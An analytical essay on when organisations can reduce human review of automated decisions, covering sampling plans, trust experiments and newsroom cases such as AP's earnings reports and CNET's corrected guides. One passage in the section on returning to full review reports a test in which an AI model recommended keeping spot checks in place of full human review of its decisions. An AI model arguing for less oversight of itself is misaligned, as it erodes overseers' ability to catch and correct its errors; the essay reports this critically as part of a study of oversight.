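In a blind second read, two reviewers check the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. The outputs are real cases, so nobody has to guess what the software's mistakes look like. Suppose each reviewer finds 40 errors, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that each finds about half of all errors and that there are about 80 in total. Together they found 60, so they both missed about 20. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone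 to spot, because both reviewers will tend to miss those.

### When the record stops applying

Dodge's formula assumes the process is in "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant chance of error and independence between items. Automated decisions often meet neither condition.

The mix of cases can change. A clean record on allergy tablets is little evidence of how well a system will handle blood thinners, and a benefits system tested on employees may make more errors when many self-employed people apply. An organisation can keep separate records for each kind of case, but this takes longer. With ten kinds of case, the organisation would need 300 clean cases of each, or 3,000 in all, to support an error rate below 1% for every kind.

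A model update can also void the record, because the earlier results came from different software. If reviewers check 100 cases a month and the vendor updates the model every month, they will never collect 300 clean cases from one version. The organisation could run each new version on old cases with known answers, though a vendor that has seen those cases may tune the software to them. The consultant on underwater vehicles described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

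Errors are also often correlated. Suppose 300 clean renewals cover 30 drugs, and the software's mistakes come from faulty dosage tables, each affecting every patient on a given drug. The record then contains about 30 independent tests rather than 300, and it can't rule out that nearly 10% of drugs have faulty tables.

Similar problems arise when one AI system checks another. A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues wanted one system to write code and another to produce its safeguards, much as companies have different people write and test software. If the same model produced both, both could reflect the same misunderstanding.

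Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the errors released even without statistical control, but the limit is higher. With a clean run of 100 and spot checks on one case in ten, it rises from 1.1% to about 8.2%. In the worst case, the software gets 100 cases right under full review, then gets every case wrong under spot checks. Reviewers need ten cases on average to find an error, so nine wrong outputs are released in every 110 cases. Only an opponent who could time the errors would be likely to repeat this pattern, but an update that arrives just after review has been cut could produce it once.

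A less extreme change can do damage for longer. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 10% during spot checks, an average of 100 more cases pass before reviewers find an error, and about nine wrong outputs go out in the meantime. There is a 5% chance that reviewers still won't have found one after 300 cases. An organisation shouldn't wait for spot checks if it already knows that something has changed. It should restore full review immediately after an update, a new type of case, a jump in successful appeals or a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

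### Going back to full review

Dodge's original plan restores full review after a single error. Hryniewicz calls this its weakest point, because frequent switching causes organisational problems. In 1951 Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, published two gentler versions. In one, inspectors keep spot-checking after an error and return to full checking only if they find another within a set number of spot checks. With that number at 100 and the other settings unchanged, software that was wrong 1% of the time would return to full review after about 2,600 cases handled under spot checking, instead of 1,000. Reviewers would check about 16% of all cases, and about 0.84% of outputs would go out wrong. In the other version, inspectors also check the next four items after an error, which adds some protection against sudden deterioration.

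Later plans allowed more gradual changes. In 1955, Lieberman and Solomon added several levels of sampling, so that inspectors checked fewer items as the record of good items grew. This is closer to staged withdrawal than Dodge's single step.

Australia uses a rule of this kind at its border. Under the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, importers of selected plant and animal products qualify for a lower rate of checking once they pass a set number of checks in a row, and after a failure they return to 100%. The department sets the numbers for each type of product and reviews them regularly, and its software switches importers between rates automatically. In the department's *USA Lemons and Limes Compliance Based Inspection Scheme Pilot Program* (2016), importers had to pass five inspections, after which each consignment had a 25% chance of inspection.

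Five clean inspections are weak evidence that an importer complies, since an importer whose consignments failed 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all five. The department relies on continued inspection and on importers' wish to avoid going back to full checks. The prospect of full review can't motivate software, but it might motivate the vendor if the contract made the vendor pay for the extra reviewers.

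The scheme also shows how hard it is to estimate an error rate from this kind of record. Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, found that dividing the number of failures by the number of inspections can give a biased estimate, because the results determine when each stage of inspection ends. They also assumed that inspectors notice every problem, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

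A newer method, from *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), restores review gradually. Reviewers check every decision in which the software's confidence falls below a threshold, plus a random sample of the rest. The user sets the share of the software's errors that may go unreviewed, say 10%. If reviewers find an error in the random sample, the threshold rises sharply and more cases go to review. If they find an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. With a 5% sample, one error above the threshold raises it as much as 170 errors below would lower it.

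This method works even if the case mix changes or errors are correlated. However, the proof assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. In one plausible setup, with a 5% spot check and a step size of 0.05, the software would have to make 400 errors before the method could guarantee a result within ten percentage points of the target. Software that is wrong 1% of the time would need about 40,000 cases to make that many.

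Neither approach will work if the organisation has already let its reviewers go. Moving from a 10% sample to full review means ten times as much checking, perhaps overnight. Former reviewers may also be out of practice. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so loss of skill may not explain the whole drop.

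Gan and Gan argue that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". In their hypothetical example, reviewers lose 10% of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to help. To stay good enough until then, they would have to start with about 37% more skill than the job needs. Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licences active, and those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. An organisation could similarly require its reviewers to check a minimum number of cases without help from software. If it couldn't restore full review in time, it could delay the decisions or suspend the service.

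Organizations will also face pressure never to return to a higher level of review. Doing so costs money, creates a queue and amounts to admitting a problem, and the managers who would have to order it may be the ones who cut review. The software may add to the pressure. In a test conversation in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), an AI model that decided which legal documents were confidential recommended keeping weekly spot checks instead of having a person review every decision.

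Cheng and colleagues' approval requirement suits decisions to reduce review, but restoring it shouldn't have to wait for approval. The Australian software restores review as soon as an officer records a failure. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure, and a manager who wants to avoid full review could classify errors as minor. A person outside the team that runs the system could make that judgement instead.

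### Earning trust or justifying it

A rule like Dodge's can justify a company's trust that no more than about 1.1% of outputs will go out wrong, provided that its reviewers are good and the rule's assumptions hold. It does not establish whether patients or claimants will trust the system.

Cheng and colleagues think that gradual withdrawal of human oversight builds trust. They say that driver-assistance features took over from drivers step by step, which let society's trust grow, and that skipping steps with AI agents could reduce public confidence. But they cite no measurements of trust before and after each step, so their claim is a hypothesis. Drivers also used those features themselves and could learn when to take over, but when software processes a benefit claim, the claimant sees one decision and none of the checking.

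Stages alone are not enough. Utah's plan for prescription renewals had written stages from the start, but most of the state's medical board still asked for the plan to be suspended, partly because nobody had consulted the board. People may also disagree about the error rate a rule accepts. With the settings in the worked example, a company would have to tell the public that it would issue about 77 wrong decisions in every 10,000. A defence engineer told Bosch and colleagues that even customers who accept some errors in principle struggle to say how many.

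A company could give people better reasons to trust the rule by publishing it before the first cut in review, then publishing the spot-check results and the dates on which it restored full review. It could also count each successful appeal as an error, so that people affected by the decisions could help restore full review. Even someone who doubted the software could then see that its mistakes led to more human oversight.

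The public might react badly when reviewers return. A statistician would see a return to full review as the plan working as intended, but news outlets might report it as a failure of the software. The experiments on visible human involvement don't show which reaction is more likely, because they didn't test a rule that brings reviewers back. Dodge's plan also assumes that a new run of clean cases makes up for an error, and people who have lost trust in the software may not agree.

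## Whether early errors leave lasting distrust

If patients who see software fail in its first month still distrust it years later, fixing the software would not quickly restore the trust an organisation lost by ending review too early. The four-premise argument for keeping a visible human depends on distrust lasting this long.

Researchers have good evidence that a failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. Enough successes could still repair the damage, so withdrawing oversight early would do serious harm only if the distrust persisted after the software became reliable. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

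### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally that a person updates after each thing a system does. The person keeps one total, a, for successes and another, b, for failures, and

trust = a/(a + b)

The starting values of a and b stand for the person's attitude before any experience. Each success then adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. Guo and Yang estimated these amounts separately for each person and found that, for most people, failures counted more than successes.

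Suppose trust is a/(a + b), where a and b both start at 2, each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. These weights are illustrative. If the system gets five of its first ten decisions right, a rises to 7 and b to 17, so trust falls from 0.5 to 0.29. The person then has to see 61 successes in a row before trust reaches 0.8. If the system gets nine of the ten right, trust rises to 0.69 and reaches 0.8 after nine more successes in a row.

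Trust takes longer to recover for people who see few decisions, such as a patient with about four renewals a year. If the first renewal is wrong, trust reaches 0.8 after 18 correct ones, or four and a half years. If the first is right, it reaches 0.8 after five more correct ones, or a little over a year.

Continuing errors also limit how far trust can rise. At a trust of 0.8, one failure cancels the trust gained from 12 successes, so a system must be right about 92% of the time to stay at that level. If it is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.75, however well the system started. Some apparently lasting distrust may therefore be a response to errors that are still happening.

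In this model, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. Five failures in 71 decisions leave trust at 0.8 whether they come first or last. An early failure does cause a bigger drop at the time, because the person has seen few successes to set against it. A failure on the first decision lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.29, while a first failure after 100 successes lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.95. But later successes gradually reduce the damage from both. If early errors do leave permanent distrust, people must be doing something the model doesn't include.

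Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The model's typical error in predicting a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Most people's trust fluctuated at first and then settled, but some people's kept fluctuating, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. The model also assumes that reliability stays constant, so this test provides little evidence about trust in a system that improves.

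### When the system improves but trust doesn't

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. Participants judged which of two colours dominated an image, with a recommendation from the aid. For one group, the aid's reliability declined from 100% to 50%, and trust started high and then fell. For another group, reliability improved from 50% to 100%, but trust still fell. According to the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect.

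The tally makes quite different predictions, which the table shows for a case where reliability changes by ten points every 50 trials and people learn whether each recommendation was right.

| Trials completed | Predicted trust, aid improves from 50% to 100% | Predicted trust, aid declines from 100% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
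| 250 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both groups see 225 right recommendations and 75 wrong ones, so they should end with equal trust, and trust in the improving aid should rise from the second block onward.

In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and this time trust grew. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

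How far the finding applies depends on how accurate the aid was at the start. When there are only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and participants were right to distrust it. Nobody proposes to withdraw human review from software that bad. The doctors in Utah's pilot agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. The aid that began at 70% accuracy is closer to the systems in dispute, and the group that used it came to trust it more.

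Participants also got no feedback, so they could judge the aid only against their own answers. For someone who is right 70% of the time, a coin-toss aid would match their answers on 50% of images and a perfect aid on 70%, so even an improvement from useless to perfect would look modest. The lab suggests that participants may also have decided early on that the aid was bad and stopped checking it. But the lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because trust grew in an aid that improved from 70% to 100% accuracy, even though its agreement with the same person would have risen by even less, from 58% to 70%.

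People who say they distrust a system may still use it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the colour task with 80 people. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Dependence was the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. Trust stayed flat in both groups. Dependence rose by about two percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about three in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

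An organisation that relied on surveys would have missed this change in behaviour. Participants' final accuracy followed the aid's reliability more clearly, but this is weaker evidence of growing dependence than it may seem, because someone who always switched to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements would also have done better as the aid improved.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) found that trust stayed near its starting level in both groups, even though all 80 participants saw the correct answer after every trial. This feedback should have helped if people fail to update their trust because they can't see an aid improve. People who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. Even in the last block, when their aid was right half the time and the other group's was always right, they trusted it more on average.

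Of the three experiments, this one best supports the idea that first impressions last. But its analysis has 452 degrees of freedom from only 80 people, which suggests that it counted each person's repeated ratings as separate evidence, so the gap between the groups is probably less certain than the published statistics imply. The 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback, found no such gap. All three experiments also came from one lab and used the same simple task.

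### When trust recovers

Drivers in a simulator were much more forgiving. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people made three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each in a car that drove itself. They could watch videos on a tablet, but remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. In the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The swerves came early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the others.

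Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times in each drive. Among those with early failures, trust fell immediately after the first failure, was already rising ten seconds after the second ended, and recovered fully before the end of the drive. Timing made no clear difference to the initial loss, which was 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. With only 20 drivers in each group, the true gap could easily be ten points in either direction.

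Each driver had already spent about half an hour with a self-driving car before the early failures, including one drive in which it was highly reliable, so the failures were not really first impressions. The researchers told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but some trust from the earlier drives may have carried over.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think this is because the studies measured trust differently. One study asked people only at the end and found that late failures did more damage, perhaps because people remembered them better. Another added up ratings from the whole session and found that early failures did more damage. That total includes all of the slow recovery after an early failure, but it misses most of the recovery after a late failure if the session ends soon afterward.

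Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, also measured trust only at the end. Their 364 participants watched a classifier label 14 images for a military or social media task, with at most one false alarm. Average trust on a five-point scale was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when the error on that image was minor. All the significant differences were in the military setting.

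Some participants in the social media setting forgave a serious error on the first image. One wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Participants in the military setting were more likely to stay wary. The results are evidence against the idea that early errors always do the most harm, but they can't show whether any distrust lasted beyond the session.

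### What might explain the difference

The bad period was much longer in the colour task, where the improving aid makes 60 mistakes in its first 150 trials under the schedule in the table. The drivers saw two failures, and the car drove well before, between and after them. They could also see that it was staying in its lane, whereas participants in the colour task couldn't check a recommendation without being told the answer. But Holland and Neyedli did tell them, and trust still didn't rise, so visible improvement may not be enough to raise trust.

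The drivers also seem to have given more weight to recent events. Shrinking both totals in the tally by 10% before each new decision could allow for this, because old events would gradually count less. It would then take 19 successes in a row to reach 0.8 from the same bad start, with a at 7 and b at 17, instead of 61, and seven from the good start instead of nine.

This version fits the drivers' quick recovery and the damage from late errors in the image experiment. It doesn't fit Rittenberg's improving group, whose trust kept falling even when nearly all of the aid's recent advice was right, as if they had stopped keeping track of its accuracy. If patients behave like the drivers, a bad first month might not matter much by the end of the year, but if they behave like Rittenberg's group, better software won't restore their trust.

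Drivers could also take the wheel, and having some control seems to make people more tolerant of errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast pupils' maths scores and offered them a statistical model, after telling them that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 reduced use only from 71% to 68%.

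Control had a smaller benefit in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, where it raised use of the model by 7 percentage points. However, the alternative to the model there was another person's estimates, not the participant's own.

In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues tested how 818 people responded to seeing the model err. In a first round of ten forecasts, some participants had to use the model's figures and others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been. Only those who couldn't adjust the figures became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. When participants chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's figures chose to use them unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

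This is some of the best evidence that human involvement at the start can make people more willing to do without it later. But the humans involved were the participants themselves, and nobody took their control away. In every group, the most popular choice for the second round was a method that allowed adjustments. People who had been required to use the model's figures unchanged may also have just wanted a chance to change them.

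### People who stop using the system

In most of these experiments, participants kept seeing the system's output whether they trusted it or not. Outside a laboratory, people who lose trust in a system can often switch to an alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied that choice in five experiments. In four of them, participants saw forecasts from a statistical model, a human, both or neither, then chose whether the model's or the human's next forecasts would decide their bonus.

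People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human in every experiment. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who watched both the model and the human saw the model do better. When the task was to rank American states by their number of departing air passengers, human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing a human make mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

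Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In one experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. This suggests that an organisation should publish its software's error rate before people encounter the errors. However, the people who forecast maths scores knew the model's average error, and two-thirds of them still refused to use the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts.

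The 2015 experiments recorded people's choices soon after they saw the errors, so they don't show that people stay away. But leaving a service can make distrust last, even without a grudge. A patient who goes back to a doctor after the software handles one renewal badly never sees the good renewals that might have restored their trust. Their opinion of the software will then change only if they hear about it from the news or other people. The laboratory experiments may therefore understate how long distrust lasts among people who have an alternative.

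Lasting distrust may be hard for the organisation to notice. As the most distrustful users leave, average trust among the remaining users goes up. A company that surveyed only its current customers could conclude that trust was recovering even though no one had changed their mind.

### Testing the claim directly

The experiments on changing reliability varied how well the system worked, but none varied whether a human reviewer was present. They also mostly measured the trust of people operating the system or taking its advice. They therefore can't show that removing reviewers early makes it harder to gain the trust of patients or claimants later. A reviewer might prevent a bad start, but only by catching errors, and an organisation could also prevent one by waiting for better software.

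There is little evidence about people who encounter automated systems but don't operate them. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, pedestrians rated their trust in the signals automated vehicles use to communicate with them. The average rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they had seen the signals work, then fell to 4.04, below its starting point, after they had also seen malfunctions. The comparison doesn't show whether trust later recovered.

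*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the usual oversight roles. A human adviser made errors, and an AI assistant stepped in proactively, reactively or not at all. The errors lowered trust in the adviser, and the AI's involvement did not significantly change the size of the loss. This is a reason to doubt that a second party always reduces the trust lost through the first one's mistakes, though a human might be better at reassuring people about software.

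Most studies are also too short. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place within a single session, so it can't show whether the effects persist. It cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. These experts used the system at work, so they had far more chances to learn about it than a patient with four renewals a year.

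A direct test would follow people who receive automated decisions. Participants might spend several months trading in a simulated marketplace, with real money at stake, while software settles their refund claims. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups.

| | Few early errors | Many early errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible human reviewer at first** | Group A | Group B |
| **No human reviewer** | Group C | Group D |

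After the first month, the researchers would announce that the reviewers were leaving and give all four groups the same reliable software. Group A would need to have received as many wrong decisions as group C, and group B as many as group D. Otherwise the experiment would mix up the effect of seeing a human with the effect of getting better decisions. The researchers would measure trust and use before the change, just after it and for months afterwards, and would keep surveying people who quit.

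Let T be a group's average trust at the end. Early errors then leave lasting damage of T_C − T_D without a human and T_A − T_B with one. If a visible human protects trust while the software is still making mistakes, we should find that

T_C − T_D > T_A − T_B

If the two differences are equal but large, early errors do lasting harm and the human reviewer doesn't reduce it. If both are close to zero, people forgive early errors once the software improves, and the reviewer has no lasting damage to prevent. Comparing groups A and C would also show whether having a reviewer at the start leaves people more trusting after the reviewer has gone. A fifth group, whose reviewer stayed to the end, would show whether people lose trust simply because the reviewer leaves.

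The experiment would need nearly 800 people in each of the four main groups, or more than 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two differences. It would also need extra people to cover dropouts. Holland and colleagues had 40 in each group.

An organisation that already plans to end full review could run a cheaper test by choosing the date at random for each site. A health system might end review at half of its clinics in March and at the rest in September, then compare how many patients in each group still used the service a year later. The March clinics would probably let through more errors over the summer, so the comparison couldn't show whether patients left because they no longer saw a human involved or because fewer errors were corrected. But ending review causes both changes at once, so a manager deciding when to end it would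 want to know their combined effect.

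## How newsrooms have cut human review of automated stories

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, stopped reviewing most of its automated stories within months of publishing the first ones. In July 2014, its staff were checking every automated report on company earnings. By October, the reports were going straight to the newspapers and websites that subscribe to AP. Newsrooms usually correct their mistakes in public, so their corrections are useful evidence of how accuracy changes when people stop reviewing stories. They are weaker evidence about trust, because they don't show how many readers noticed the mistakes or cared about them.

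### How AP stopped checking every story

AP's reporters used to write about 300 stories each quarter on the profits announced by companies listed on the American stock market. In June 2014, Colford announced on AP's behalf in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* that software could produce up to 4,400 a quarter. Automated Insights supplied the software, and Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures.

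The software fills in templates whose wording people settled in advance. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) reproduces AP's January 2015 story on Apple's results. Analysts surveyed by Zacks had expected average earnings of $2.60 a share and Apple had earned $3.06, so the software used a sentence for companies that beat forecasts. It then made the same comparison for revenue. In an annotated story about a loss at FedEx, Nieman Reports explained that even a phrase like "falls short" came from a strict vocabulary AP had defined.

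AP planned to check each story at first, then move to spot checks once it had worked out any problems. Five reporters compared the test stories with the companies' press releases and checked everything from spelling to sums, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. In July Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, told Poynter (2014) that people had checked every story published so far. AP stopped checking every story in October, after about three months, or roughly one round of quarterly results.

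In the Tow Center's *For News Organizations*, Tom Kent, AP's standards editor, recommended the same staged withdrawal to other newsrooms. He said editors should check each story until the error rate is acceptable, then let the software publish by itself and make occasional spot checks. When AP announced its own plan, it gave no figure for an acceptable error rate and no condition for bringing back full review.

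AP staff found "a fair number of errors" during testing. White says in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that by January 2015 AP was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, with "far fewer errors" than when reporters wrote them. Ferrara told Columbia Journalism Review that the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the software didn't make typos or swap digits. But the number of stories grew faster than the error rate fell.

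| | Stories a quarter | Error rate | Wrong stories a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters, before July 2014 | 300 | 7% | 21 |
| Software, January 2015 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| Software, expected by the end of 2015 | 4,700 | 1% | 47 |

On these figures, AP published more wrong stories after automation than before, even though each story was much more likely to be right. Most of the extra stories covered companies that AP had previously ignored, so without automation readers would have had no AP story about them. If each check took five minutes and reviewers fixed 40% of the mistakes, keeping full review would have taken staff about 390 hours a quarter and fixed 19 of the 4,700 stories.

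AP had invested in Automated Insights, so it was not a neutral judge of the software, and its 1% error rate is hard to verify. Columbia Journalism Review found thousands of Google results for corrections to stories generated by Automated Insights. At a 1% error rate, AP would have published fewer than 300 stories with errors by the end of 2015. But many websites carry the same AP story, so one correction can produce many search results.

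Investors seem to have acted on the unchecked stories. *Automated Content Production* (Diakopoulos, 2019) describes a study of 2,433 companies whose earnings AP hadn't covered before automation. About two-thirds of them had received some automated coverage by October 2015, and trading in their shares rose by about 11% relative to the rest. This is evidence that investors relied on the stories, but not necessarily that they trusted unreviewed news, because AP's label identified each story as generated by software but didn't indicate whether anyone had checked it.

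### What a reviewer would have caught

In July 2015 AP's software reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71% since January. Adjusted for a stock split, the price had more than doubled. Netflix had split each share into seven, and the software had no rule for splits. A new share cost about 29% as much as an old one had in January, so seven new shares cost about 203% as much. Because the prices in the story were correct, an editor who only compared it with the data might not have stopped it, but one who knew anything about Netflix's year probably would have.

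AP also has automatic checks that alert an editor to extreme anomalies in the data. Diakopoulos gives the example of a share price that drops by 90%. A check set at that level would not have flagged the Netflix story.

The *Los Angeles Times* uses a program called Quakebot to write short stories from US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake alerts. In June 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. According to iMediaEthics, researchers had been updating the earthquake's record when a software fault at the USGS changed the year to 2025 and sent the record out as a new alert. The date was eight years in the future, which should have revealed the mistake. The BBC reported in *California earthquake alarm sounded* that few other news organisations reacted to the alert because of the date.

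It isn't clear whether anyone at the paper read the story first. A spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot story before publication, but the paper described the tweet it deleted as automated. Quakebot's creator, Ken Schwencke, had also said in Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles* that only stories about smaller earthquakes went to the copy desk, while Quakebot published those about earthquakes of magnitude 6.0 and above by itself. If that was still the rule in 2017, the paper had dropped review for the alerts that would frighten the most people if they were false. Review needn't have caused much delay, since after one real earthquake Schwencke read the draft and had it online within three minutes of feeling the shaking.

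Human review had already failed at the paper in May 2015, when the USGS mistook signals from earthquakes in Japan and Alaska for three earthquakes in California, and an editor approved Quakebot's stories about them. The alerts contained no error as obvious as a date in the future, so the editor needed a second source. Columbia Journalism Review suggests using the USGS's published count of tweets that mention earthquakes, which was zero a minute for the false alarms and 56 a minute for the real earthquake off Japan.

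After the 2017 mistake, the USGS began having a person confirm automatic alerts. That check protects every newsroom that uses the alerts, so it may be more useful than an extra editor at any one of them.

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest American newspaper company, began publishing automated reports on high school sports in several cities. Duffy's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, published by CNN, describes a *Columbus Dispatch* story that opened with raw placeholders instead of the two teams' mascots. Readers also mocked the missing player names and phrases like "close encounter of the athletic kind", according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). Gannett paused the project within days. Awful Announcing noted that Gannett's supplier, Lede AI, had advertised on its website that its software published stories to clients'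 sites automatically.

Anyone who read the first line would have caught the missing mascots, and so would a simple program that searched for unfilled placeholders. A reviewer might not have removed the odd phrase, though. Jay Allred, Lede AI's co-founder, said in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that a person had written the phrase and that two more people check everything in Lede AI's database. The phrase had also appeared for years on Richland Source, the Ohio news site Allred runs. The interviewer found more than 140 articles on the site from that year with the same phrase or a similar one.

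The placeholders came from custom code that Lede AI had written for the Gannett launch. Years of stories on Richland Source had tested the old code but not the new code.

CNET, a technology news site, published factual errors in AI-drafted articles even though it had kept human review. In November 2022 it began using an AI system to draft short guides to personal finance. CNET said in January 2023 that editors prepared the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. After someone pointed out factual errors in one guide, CNET audited all 77. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported that 41 had corrections.

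CNET said that only a small number of its automated stories needed substantial changes. CBS News reported that one guide had suggested $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year. The correct figure is $300. Other stories contained phrases too close to published work, which either the plagiarism checker had missed or an editor had failed to check properly.

An editor had the chance to catch the interest error, and a careful one could have. CNET's problem was that its reviewers corrected only a small share of mistakes (a low *c*). A small independent audit would have exposed this early. Rechecking five of the 77 guides at random, as thoroughly as CNET eventually did, would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one that needed a correction.

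### Why a record with templates doesn't transfer to language models

AP's earnings reports and Gannett's sports reports came from templates. Newer systems mostly use language models, which generate text from patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. Journalists often call both "AI". Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters' names on AI-written articles*, for example, is about a publisher that uses AI to rewrite whole stories, but it also mentions AP's earnings reports. A newsroom that relies on AP's experience to judge a language model will underestimate how much checking the model's stories need.

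With templates, people do much of the review before the software writes anything. Diakopoulos describes a British project in which four writers could produce 15 templates a week, each able to generate 250 local versions of a story. An editor who reads the 15 templates has read almost all the wording in 3,750 stories. The remaining errors come mostly from bad data, as with Quakebot, or from situations the rules don't cover, as with the Netflix split. Once someone fixes a faulty rule, the fix applies to every later story.

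Templates aren't always reliable, though. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* describes a project that published nearly 22,000 fully automated articles about an election campaign. The articles had a high error rate, mostly because of errors in the source data. The team also found that adding more kinds of insight to a story quickly made the system hard to manage. A template with ten independent yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, and nobody is likely to test them all. The Norwegian News Agency dealt with this by not automating stories about football matches in which something exceptional had happened.

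A good record with one template system may not transfer to another. When AP moved on to college sports in 2015, Ferrara found the project harder than expected. Coaches often entered the statistics themselves, without strict verification.

A language model can write a sentence that nobody has approved and that includes a claim found in none of its sources. For example, it can attribute an invented quotation to a real person or give a false reason for a fall in profits. Any sentence can contain such an error, so longer stories are more likely to have one. If one sentence in 500 contains an invented fact, about 4% of 20-sentence stories will contain at least one.

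These mistakes can also be harder to see. A template's errors are often obvious, like a missing mascot or an earthquake dated in the future. Early language models made obvious errors too. Diakopoulos quotes a machine-written summary of a motor race that claimed one driver was another's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". Current models write fluently even when the facts are wrong, so a reviewer has to compare each claim with its source, which takes much longer than looking for odd sentences.

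Editors can still establish a language model's track record by checking enough of its stories against their sources. A newsroom can also use ordinary software to check that every figure in a draft matches the data and every quotation matches a transcript. Explanations of why something happened are much harder to check this way, and a story with the right numbers can still give the wrong cause.

### AI-written news in 2025 and 2026

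Many newsrooms that publish text from language models still promise human review. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in the Netherlands, who described adopting AI under supervision while they tested its limits and wrote guidelines. The study relies on their own accounts, so it can't measure how many mistakes the supervision catches.

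In December 2025 the news site Business Insider began a month-long pilot of AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". Editors oversaw the stories, which ranged from obituaries of chief executives to reports on lottery jackpots, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Four months earlier the site had removed two freelance essays that appeared to be AI-written.

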